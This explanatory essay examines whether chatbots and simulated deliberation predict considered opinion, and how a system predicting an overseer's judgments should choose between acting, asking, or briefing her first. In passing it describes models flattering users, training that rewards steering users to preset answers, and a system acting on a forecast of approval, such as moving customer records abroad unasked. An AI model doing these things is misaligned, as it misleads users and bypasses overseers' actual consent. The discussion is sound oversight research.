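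The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, and each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after a text conversation with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The researchers gave the models no instructions except to keep their own names and makers secret, because they wanted to measure the effect of ordinary use rather than deliberate persuasion. Conversations on the topics lasted 10 minutes on average.

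About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the two points individuals moved in the 21 deliberative polls that researchers checked for polarisation. Both figures include some random variation.

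Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average shift on each proposal with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The researchers found no evidence of an association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so discussing the relevant subject seems to have mattered.

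These p-values show that the shifts were probably related, but they don't measure how closely. With 29 independent proposals, a correlation of about 0.43 gives p = 0.02, and with 36, a correlation of about 0.42 gives p = 0.01. Proposals on the same topic tend to move together, so a test that allows for this would need a stronger correlation to reach the same p-value. Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both sets of shifts makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

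Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean the conversations predicted the considered judgments. Suppose a deliberative poll moved average opinion on four proposals, and two chatbots moved it as follows.

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift with chatbot A | Shift with chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | +1.0 | +0.20 | +2.0 |
| Carbon tax | +0.4 | +0.08 | +1.4 |
| Biofuels | −0.2 | −0.04 | +0.8 |
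| Coal subsidies | −0.8 | −0.16 | +0.2 |
| Average miss | – | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Both chatbots' shifts correlate perfectly with the poll's, because correlation ignores how large the shifts are overall and whether they all lean one way. A forecast of no change would miss by 0.60 on average. Chatbot A does a little better, with a skill of 0.20, while chatbot B does much worse and gets the direction wrong on two of the four proposals. Anyone using chatbot conversations to forecast a poll would first have to estimate how much to scale their effects up or down, then test that scaling on proposals not used in the estimate.

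These findings are averages over many people, so the association doesn't show that the individuals who changed their minds after talking to a chatbot would also have done so in a deliberative poll. The experiment couldn't test this because different people took part in the chatbot conversations and the poll.

People's opinions also became more spread out after they talked to a chatbot. The standard deviation of their ratings rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the conversations (+0.03).

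Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a group of strangers would not do, but their data can't confirm this. The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). Deliberation may not have caused all of the narrowing in the polls, since opinions among the Meta controls drew closer together without it.

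Another limitation is that Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. Some of the largest shifts in Dallas were on immigration proposals, and the comparison doesn't show whether chatbots would have moved people in the same direction on those proposals.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against training language models to score well on the benchmark. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain that a correlation of 1 is not the goal, although a zero or negative one would be concerning. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll with faulty or one-sided arguments, or in the opposite direction by telling them something true that the poll's briefing had left out. The comparison also assumes that another random sample would have changed its mind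 in broadly the same way.

Training a model to reproduce the opinion shifts recorded in deliberative polls would reward it for pushing users towards answers chosen in advance. The polls were used as a standard in order to measure whether a model had informed its users, and its score would no longer measure that.

### Re-running the South Korean reactor poll

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of participants to simulate the 2017 poll in which a South Korean panel decided that the country should finish two nuclear reactors. The commission that ran the poll had released individual records from its first survey, and Jang and colleagues drew 498 of these to match the real panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age.

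For each record, they gave a language model a short profile listing the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and told it to answer as that person. The profile did not include what the respondent had said about the reactors. They call each simulated person an agent.

The agents first chose in private between resuming and halting construction. They then read a summary of each side's case, about 340 Korean characters long, and chose again. Next, they debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read everything said so far, added two to four sentences, and chose again in private after the round ended. Jang and colleagues ran the poll with six models and recorded what share of the agents who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

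| | At the start | After reading | After the debate | Final miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| No-change forecast | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 10.1 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 14.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 16.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 22.3 |
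| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 28.6 |

All six simulated polls ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The closest simulation missed by about 10 points. Predicting no change from the panel's initial split would have missed by 2.2 points, roughly one standard error for a poll of this size. The closest model had a skill of about −3.6 (1 − 10.1/2.2).

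The comparison somewhat favors the no-change forecast, which uses the panel's real initial answers, while the agents had to predict them. Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started within the margin of error of the real panel, and it then moved away. But the agents' changes were also wrong. Reading the summaries reduced support for finishing the reactors in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while support in the real panel rose by 2.3 points. The debate then changed the agents' support by as much as 18 points, while the panel's final deliberation barely changed its support.

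Averaging several models helps only when their errors cancel out. Before the debate, the six models' average was 54.8 percent, close to the real 57.0, because some models were far too high and others far too low. After the debate it was 41.5 percent, because all six were too low. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated debaters drifted towards the underlying model's own position, whatever character they were playing. That could explain why the models erred in the same direction, but so could the two summaries, which every agent read.

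### Giving the agents the real initial answers

In another version, Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its respondent had taken in the first survey, which is the information the no-change forecast uses. The final shares rose to between 43.2 and 53.8 percent, so the best model was still off by 5.4 points, more than twice the error of the no-change forecast.

Even this improvement came mostly from copying. After reading the summaries, 30 to 49 percent of these agents, depending on the model, had chosen the side opposite their respondent's. Once Jang and colleagues told them their respondent's side, 88 to 100 percent of them ended up on it.

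The remaining error seems to come largely from people who had no initial opinion. About 36 percent of the panel were undecided in the first survey, and Jang and colleagues did not assign a side to the agents representing them. The other 64 percent split 57 to 43 in favour of finishing the reactors, so they would contribute 36.6 points of support if none of them switched sides. To reach GPT-4.1-mini's total of 53.8 percent, about 48 percent of the undecided agents would have had to favour finishing the reactors ((53.8 − 36.6) / 35.8 = 0.48). For DeepSeek-V4.1, the figure is 18 percent. These are rough estimates because some agents did switch sides, but they suggest that the models moved undecided agents towards halting, whereas most undecided people in the real poll came to support finishing the reactors.

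The no-change forecast avoids this error by assuming that the undecided will split like everyone else, as they roughly did in South Korea.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

To see whether agents changed their answers because of what others said, Jang and colleagues ran the same poll with each agent on its own. Each agent still made statements over three rounds but saw only its own earlier ones.

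When the agents worked alone, all six models again ended with a majority for halting, and their final shares were within 9 points of the shares after a debate. In four of the six, the agents that worked alone ended up closer to the real panel than those that debated. The agents would therefore have changed their answers a good deal without any replies, so a change of position during a simulated debate isn't good evidence of persuasion.

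Jang and colleagues then tested how agents respond to the source of an argument. After an agent had read the summaries and chosen a side, they showed it an argument for the other side with one of four labels. The argument was the same under every label.

| Model | The agent's own last turn | No source | An expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
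| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

The figures are the shares of agents that moved to the side the argument supported. In every model, more agents moved when the argument had no source than when it came from another participant. They were most likely to move when the argument appeared to be their own, perhaps because language models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have just written.

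Jang and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they tested only agents. People might also discount a stranger's argument, though it is hard to imagine nine in ten of them switching sides after being told they had just argued for the other side. The test does show that agents' answers depend heavily on how the software presents the conversation, which has little to do with the argument's merits.

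### What the simulation can and can't rule out

A language model might get the right result from memory. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether this information affected the results, the researchers repeated the simulation with an invented plant name. Three models ended up further from the real result, and none came more than 2 points closer. The information evidently didn't help the agents reproduce the outcome, and a lack of it can't explain their errors.

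When real groups, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the models correctly identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of support within each group were off by an average of 10 to 32 points. A model like this might help identify who is likely to disagree about a reactor, but not how many people support it.

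The experiment's design probably made the task harder than necessary. The agents had only five facts about each person, whereas an overseer's predictor could learn from hundreds of her past decisions. The real panel had a 70-page sourcebook and spent three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had two paragraphs and a short exchange. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and turning it on might improve the predictions.

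This poll also favoured the no-change forecast, because the panel's overall split hardly moved. In Dallas, where the largest shifts were around 40 points, a 10-point error would have been a very good result. The reactor poll shows that these simulations can predict large changes that didn't happen, but testing whether they detect large real changes would require a poll in which opinion moved a lot.

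### Convincing discussions and unconvincing people

Before simulating the reactor poll, Jang and colleagues tested how well language models represent the public on other issues. They gave GPT-6-sol the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans, many with detailed life stories, and had it answer as each person. Eight questions about the environment and low birth rates each offered a choice between two policies. The share choosing a given policy differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap was 30 points when the profiles gave only sex, age, education and region, so adding life stories didn't help.

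The agents also resembled one another too closely. The researchers gave them three of the original survey questions, on which people pick their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two agents. This matters more for predicting one overseer than for predicting a total, because the simulation leaves out most of what distinguishes her from other people with the same background.

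Two other language models rated the debates as respectful and increasingly responsive, and agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. But agents who worked alone scored at least as well on justification, respect and concern for the common good. Debates in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well on most measures as those in which 47 percent of agents did. Signs of careful reasoning in the transcripts are therefore weak evidence that agents listened to one another, let alone that real people would have reached the same conclusions.

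*Can LLMs deliberate?* compares discussions among language models with discussions among people and reports a similar problem. Groups of models scored 6.5 on a measure of diversity of perspectives, compared with 18.8 for human groups. Deliberation also brought people's views closer together but moved the models' views further apart.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict results. For the request to move old customer records abroad, a simulated debate might raise the question of who can read the records once they leave the country, and the overseer could then consider it. The agents don't need to represent anyone accurately for this use, but they do need to find the arguments that matter. Jang and colleagues couldn't test whether the agents do this, because they had no record of the arguments real people made on these issues.

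### A better test of prediction

A stronger test would need each person's answers before and after deliberation, for many people and many questions. The South Korean commission released individual records only from its first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare totals but couldn't check whether an agent's answer changed when its real counterpart's did. Researchers can request data from Stanford's polls through a form on its *Data* page. With individual answers from a few dozen polls, a forecaster could train a model on some of the polls and compare its accuracy on the rest with that of the no-change forecast and the forecast that moves answers towards the average.

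Language models may have read about the results of old polls. A forecaster could avoid this problem by publishing predictions before a new poll takes place. Organisers already fix the questions, the briefing and the first survey in advance, so the extra work would be small. The predictions would have to include issues on which opinion moves a great deal, and no one can know beforehand which those will be.

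Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate users, because running an experiment with thousands of people for every new language model would be too expensive. They would call in real people only when the simulation produces an unusual result. Before relying on the simulated users, they intend to check them against experimental data. The reactor results suggest that this check should cover how much opinions change as well as what people think at the start.

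The form of the answer also matters for an overseer. Most simulations of public opinion use fixed options. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only 11 of 53 such studies included any free text. Fixed options make scoring easy, but after an afternoon reading the contract, an overseer may well reply that the records can be transferred once the provider agrees to delete its copies on request. A predictor scored only on yes or no would get no credit for predicting that condition, and a system that acted on a predicted "yes" would transfer the records without that agreement.

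## Which answer a predictor of an overseer should aim at

A predictor can match its target perfectly and still mislead if its builders chose the wrong target. For example, an overseer might approve a request to move customer records abroad when first asked, but refuse it after spending an afternoon on the contract with a colleague from legal. Had the colleague come from finance, she might still have approved it. The builders could train the predictor on any of four targets.

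| Target | What the predictor forecasts | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | What she says when first asked | Yes |
| Considered judgment | What she says after one named process | No, if the process is an afternoon with legal |
| Range of judgments | What she would say after each of several reasonable processes | No with legal, yes with finance |
| Her own ruling | Whichever of these she has allowed for this kind of request | Perhaps "brief me first" |

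Evans and colleagues tried to predict considered judgments. A predictor could also forecast a range of answers, or the overseer could decide which answer it should aim at, but these two options are inferred from arguments about other kinds of system rather than taken from published designs.

### The initial answer

An overseer's initial answer is recorded. If she approved a transfer, the approval is in the log, and nobody has to argue about what she would have said. Checking a prediction takes her half a minute, so a builder can send her one in fifty requests, chosen at random, and count how often the predictor was wrong. The initial answer also comes from the person whose job is to give it.

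But people often ask for something because they are wrong about the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has respected Fred's decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would want if he knew better.

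A system that selects for approval can make such mistakes more common. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about his project with Ought, Evans warns against training on easily collected signals such as quick judgments or advertising revenue. These correlate with slow judgments, so the system may do well at first, but he expects them to diverge from slow judgments eventually. Suppose 100 providers bid for the records, and ten quote very low prices because their contracts let them sell the data. A system that picked a provider at random would choose one of those ten a tenth of the time, but one that picked the offer the overseer would approve most readily might do so every time.

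The initial answer doesn't have to be yes or no. A careful overseer often knows that she hasn't thought about something and says "let me look at that first", and a predictor could learn to forecast that reply too. This makes the initial answer a better target only if she notices when she needs to look. Survey respondents have given opinions on issues that the researchers invented, and a busy overseer could similarly approve a contract she hasn't read. The initial answer is therefore a sensible target mainly for requests like those she has already thought through.

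### The considered judgment after one named process

Fishkin's "deliberative discount" applies to one person as well as to a public. An overseer's approval is a better guide to what she wants if she has considered the arguments against and still approves.

One way to keep a very capable AI system in line with human preferences is to have it decide at every step as a human would. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that this is promising only if the system imitates slow judgments. A system that made thousands of careful, human-like judgments per second could do more than any person, and people could still follow its reasoning. A system that imitated hasty judgments would presumably make hasty mistakes just as quickly.

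In his talk, Evans describes an agent that takes the action that would win the most approval after slow judgment, such as five days of thought. The approval would depend on progress on the task, safety constraints and long-term effects. Evans connects this idea with the "approval-directed agents" of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can.

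Spending longer on a question doesn't always improve the judgment, though. In a pilot study for the project, accuracy on estimation questions rose from 59 percent for the quickest judgments to 79 percent for the slowest. On political statements, it rose only from 56 to 65 percent, and even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. The squared error of their stated probabilities tended to get worse, because their confidence grew more than their accuracy justified.

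A builder can discover this about political statements because fact-checkers have already ruled on them. Evans considers predicting the truth instead of the person's judgment, but rejects the idea because he ultimately wants to predict judgments that depend on preferences. Whether a saving is worth a small risk to customers' privacy depends partly on preferences, and the question has no answer key.

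### Whoever designs the process may settle the answer

Philosophers have long debated *idealised-judgment theories*, which use a more ambitious version of the considered judgment. On this view, what is good for a person is what she would want for her present self if she had full information and reasoned well. These theories explain how Fred can be wrong about which box he wants without anyone else imposing a standard on him.

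The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati are among the critics. Sobel doubts that one person could know what each of the very different lives open to her would be like and compare them fairly. Rosati questions whether someone who had changed so much would still speak with authority for the original person.

Even an afternoon's briefing raises a further difficulty. If the right answer is defined as whatever the process produces, nobody can choose between processes by checking which one gets the right answer. The choice has to rest on something else, such as a preference for calm over vivid examples, which is itself a value judgment. Full information doesn't remove the problem, because the order in which the overseer learns it could matter. If she hears about a data leak first, she may weigh the savings differently than if she first hears about the jobs they would protect. Choosing legal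 rather than finance to brief her could then decide the answer.

The best reply is that a named process is much more modest than an ideal one. The overseer can spend an afternoon with the contract, so a builder can compare the forecast with what she says afterwards, which nobody can do with a fully informed version of her. Other people can also read the briefing and object that it leaves something out.

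Hewitt and colleagues, who use deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots, concede that experts must select the briefing materials and can't do so from a "view from nowhere". They add that the standard comes from Western liberal democratic traditions and that other cultures may not share its assumptions. Specifying the process makes bias easier to spot but doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it.

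### A forecast is not consent

A patient who would agree to an operation if she read the medical literature hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, a system that correctly predicts that its overseer would approve a transfer after studying it doesn't have the overseer's approval.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make a similar point about politics. They describe the considered judgment of a deliberative poll as hypothetical, because the actual public hasn't deliberated. In their view, a people has no single will to measure, only reasonable representations of it that others can dispute. They therefore think AI-generated summaries of public opinion should guide decisions without being binding. If supporters of one representation could claim that it showed perfectly what the people want, they could silence opponents in the name of a will that those opponents supposedly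 share. Likewise, a system that treated its prediction of its overseer's considered answer as certain could dismiss her objection as a failure to reflect.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to a minipublic. The members may have good reasons for their conclusion, but those reasons haven't persuaded the people who must live with it. On Lafont's view, the Ontario assembly's 94 to 8 vote was not by itself an adequate reason for the province's voters to follow it.

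The overseer's case differs because the predictor forecasts her own judgment. But if she accepts the forecast without learning why she would have reached that conclusion, she is still deferring blindly, to a model rather than an assembly. Lafont's objection would apply in full to a predictor trained on other people's considered judgments.

Both objections are much weaker if the system uses the forecast to prepare a question. It could tell the overseer that she would probably refuse after reading the clause on reselling data, and show her the clause. She could then agree, disagree or ask for more time, and her reply would be her actual answer. But this interrupts her, which the predictor was supposed to avoid.

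### The range across several reasonable processes

If briefings from legal, finance and security would each lead the overseer to refuse, her answer doesn't depend on which one the builder chose. A predictor could therefore forecast her answer after each briefing, and the system could ask her before acting unless the forecasts agree.

Yudkowsky proposed something comparable for humanity as a whole. He wanted a future superintelligence to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", and then to act on those wishes that people shared. Because he didn't want it to imagine each person deciding alone, it would have to predict how people influence one another, which the evidence from small groups suggests is hard.

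He uses three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance to the overseer's refusal is short, because she would agree with it once she saw the clause. If a model predicted that she would refuse after ten years of moral philosophy, the distance would be much greater.

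Yudkowsky also says that where humanity's choices aren't yet predictable, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the spread and muddle in its extrapolations grow too large, a young system "does not guess", but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky would also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves, as the system extrapolates them, would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand now. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

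For the overseer, this suggests that the system should move the records only if it predicts she would approve after every reasonable briefing, and should wait for her to look at the transfer if it predicts she would refuse after even one. This rule is an inference, and it assumes that waiting is safe. If the current provider has a security hole, leaving the records there could do more harm than moving them.

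The range has practical problems too. Someone has to decide which processes are reasonable, and a long enough list will nearly always include one that leads to a different answer, so a system that acted only when every process agreed would ask the overseer about nearly everything. The builder also can't observe one overseer's whole range on a single question, because an overseer who has had the legal briefing can't come to the finance briefing fresh. Giving different briefings to similar people would mix the effect of the briefing with the differences between the people.

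Even a short list of briefings can be useful. If the system predicts different answers after each of three briefings, its forecast depends on who does the briefing, which is a good reason to ask the overseer. Evidence on whether separate deliberations agree is limited, so a builder has little basis for assuming that one process represents the others.

### The overseer's own ruling

The overseer could decide how the system should use forecasts. She might allow it to restart test servers whenever it predicts that she would say yes, but require a briefing before any transfer of customer data. Setting such rules answers the objection about consent better than any forecast can, because she has actually given permission.

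Yudkowsky's proposal includes a version of this idea. He wants people's volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the system would check whether a person wants a desire to count before counting it.

Letting the overseer decide which answer the predictor should aim at could lead to an infinite regress. If she decides without deliberating, her decision is just another initial answer. If she decides after a briefing, someone had to choose the briefing. Asking her how to choose it raises the same question again, and she may be undecided about that too.

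Yudkowsky doesn't think a person's instructions should always be final. Between friends, he writes, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He doesn't apply this rule to a genie. If Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to explain the danger but obeys when Fred orders it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

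A ruling doesn't need perfect foundations to be better than leaving the choice to the builder. One ruling may cover hundreds of requests, so it justifies days of study that a single request wouldn't. The system could show the overseer how often she had changed her mind after studying similar requests. She could also revoke the ruling if it worked badly, which is how the regress ends for most human decisions. Her employer may still need to set limits, because customers would also suffer if she waived a briefing and their data leaked.

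### What the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's agent answers

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give a mathematical design for a cautious AI system. Their idealised agent learns from rewards and can hand any decision to an overseer, called a "mentor", who may be a human. The design leaves open the choice between the mentor's initial and considered answers.

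The agent keeps many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. To judge a plan, it takes the most probable models until together they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 percent, and assumes that the worst of them is true. It then decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It finds the plan with the best worst-case value, *Y*, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value *X* of letting that mentor act in that world.
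3. It draws a random positive number *Z*, and defers to the mentor if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is 0.

Suppose *X* is 0.8, *Y* is 0.5, and *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, a distribution Cohen and Hutter give as an example. The agent then defers when *Z* is below 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time. It defers more often when it expects to gain more from the mentor.

Formally, the mentor is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far. The agent learns about this policy only from the actions the mentor picks when asked. It uses what it has learned to decide whether asking is worthwhile, but never acts on a predicted answer in the mentor's place. The predictor discussed here would go further, so Cohen and Hutter's guarantees for their agent wouldn't automatically cover it.

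The formalism therefore uses whatever answer the mentor gives, and has no term for how long the mentor thinks. The agent would get initial answers if its queries arrived as phone notifications, and considered ones if the mentor spent an afternoon on each query.

The difference affects both of the paper's main results. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. This minimum is lower if the mentor is hasty. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers can't define that event. But the mentor may be the first. If the overseer hastily approves the company's first transfer of customer data abroad, the theorem doesn't cover that transfer or later ones, which now have a precedent.

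The mentor's policy depends on the whole history, so the formalism could represent a briefing as an earlier event that changes the mentor's next answer. This is an inference from the definitions, which don't require the agent to provide a briefing.

In his online summary of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen calls the paper's agent "definitely not tractable", meaning that no computer could run it as defined. He adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

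### When to act, ask, or ask after a briefing

The choice of target matters most when the system decides whether to interrupt the overseer. The following calculation is an inference from the arguments above, not a method from any of the works cited. It treats the considered judgment as the standard and uses five quantities:

- *y* is the chance that she would say yes if asked now.
- *q* is the chance that study would reverse her initial answer, whichever it was.
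- *L* is the loss if the system acts and she would have refused after study.
- *c* is the cost of a quick question.
- *s* is the cost of asking after a briefing, including her time and the delay.

To keep the formulas short, suppose that a mistaken refusal costs nothing and that a briefing always reveals her considered judgment. The expected costs are:

- Act without asking: *L* × [*yq* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *q*)]
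- Ask now and follow her answer: *c* + *Lyq*
- Ask after a briefing: *s*

The bracket in the first line covers two risks. The overseer might say yes now but no after study, or she might say no both times. Asking her a quick question removes the second risk but not the first.

Suppose a quick question costs $10 and an afternoon's briefing costs $400. The other figures are also invented.

| Request | *y* | *q* | *L* | Act | Ask now | Ask after briefing |
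|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 99% | 1% | $100 | **$2** | $11 | $400 |
| Take the website down for maintenance on Friday | 70% | 2% | $2,000 | $616 | **$38** | $400 |
| Move customer records abroad | 95% | 10% | $20,000 | $2,800 | $1,910 | **$400** |

The system predicts the overseer's initial answer about the records with much more confidence than her initial answer about the maintenance. If it asked her only when its confidence was low, it would interrupt her about the maintenance and move the records without asking. That would be a serious mistake by the standard of her considered judgment.

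Asking now is worthwhile when *L*(1 − *y*)(1 − *q*) is greater than *c*, so it helps mainly when the system doesn't know what she would say. A briefing is better than a quick question when *Lyq* is greater than *s* − *c*, so it helps when study might change a yes that would be costly to act on. For the records, the briefing is worthwhile if *q* is above about 2 percent (390 / 19,000), so the system doesn't need a precise estimate of *q*. If the possible loss were $2,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold would be about 21 percent, and a rough guess might lead to the wrong choice.

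Evans's pilot gives some idea of how *q* grows with time. On political statements, 12 percent of answers crossed 50 percent between the 20-second and 60-second limits. Another 11 percent crossed by three minutes, and 5 percent by nine minutes. Most of the reversals came early, which suggests that a short briefing might capture much of the benefit of a long one. But participants were checking facts online, often without using all their time, and someone reviewing a contract wouldn't reach a problem on page 40 in three minutes.

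A model that predicted the overseer's considered judgment directly could sometimes save the cost of the briefing. Based on the records, acting on a predicted yes would be cheaper than the $400 briefing only if the chance of a considered refusal were below 2 percent. Predictions made with that much confidence would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time. That accuracy would be hard to reach even if overseers always gave the same answer after study, which they probably don't.

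The assumptions also need checking each time. The more harm a mistaken refusal would do, the riskier it is to follow a hasty no, and the stronger the case for a briefing. If the decision can't wait, the harm from delay may outweigh the benefit of a briefing. And if two equally reasonable briefings would lead to different answers, giving one of them doesn't settle the question.

Someone also has to supply the value of *L*. A leak of customer data costs the company money and harms people who have no say in the calculation. The overseer would have to decide how much that harm should count, and she should probably study the question first.

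### From a public's average to one person

Most of the evidence on deliberation is about groups, but *q* describes one person's answer to one question, so we can infer less about *q* from a group average than it might seem.

Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support a proposal before deliberation and 50 support it afterward. If nobody moved from no to yes, 10 of the 60 original supporters changed their minds, or 17 percent. If all 40 opponents became supporters, 50 of the 60 must have switched, or 83 percent. The group totals are the same in both cases and in every case in between.

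We can infer more about individuals from a very large shift in the average. In Dallas, Democrats' support for giving every newborn a bond fell from 62 to 21 percent, so at least 41 of every 62 original supporters, or 66 percent, stopped supporting it. Where the average hardly moved, as on the death penalty in Manchester, we can infer almost nothing about individuals. Someone building a predictor needs records of how each person answered before and after deliberating.

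Even those records would come from people unlike the overseer. She has professional knowledge and may lose her job over a bad decision, so she might reverse herself less often than a citizen discussing a new subject for a weekend. She also answers on the record, while participants in a deliberative poll answer in private. Revel and Pénigaud point out that secret voting protects people from coercion while public voting makes them accountable, and that the two can give different results. An overseer who knows that her manager will read her answer might refuse a transfer that she would have approved in private.

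Predicting an individual's answer is simpler than predicting a public's in one respect, because it doesn't require a rule for combining answers. An example from Revel and Pénigaud could apply to a team of seven overseers deciding whether to keep records where they are, move them within the country or move them abroad. Four overseers rank the options in that order. Two put moving them within the country first, moving them abroad second and keeping them last. The seventh prefers moving them abroad, then moving them within the country, then keeping them. If the team counts first choices, keeping the records wins with four votes. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, moving them within the country wins by 9 points to 8. A predictor for a team therefore needs a voting rule as well as a target.

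For a single overseer, the best estimate of *q* would come from her own answers. The system could record her first response to each of a random sample of unfamiliar requests, brief her on each request, and then ask her again. If she reversed herself on 10 out of 100, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a standard error of 3 points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03). Some of those reversals would come from ordinary inconsistency, not the briefing.

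At $400 each, 100 briefings would cost $40,000 and still might not show whether she should be briefed before she decides on the customer records. Even if she never reversed herself in 100 requests, her true reversal rate could be as high as about 3 percent, which is enough to justify that briefing.
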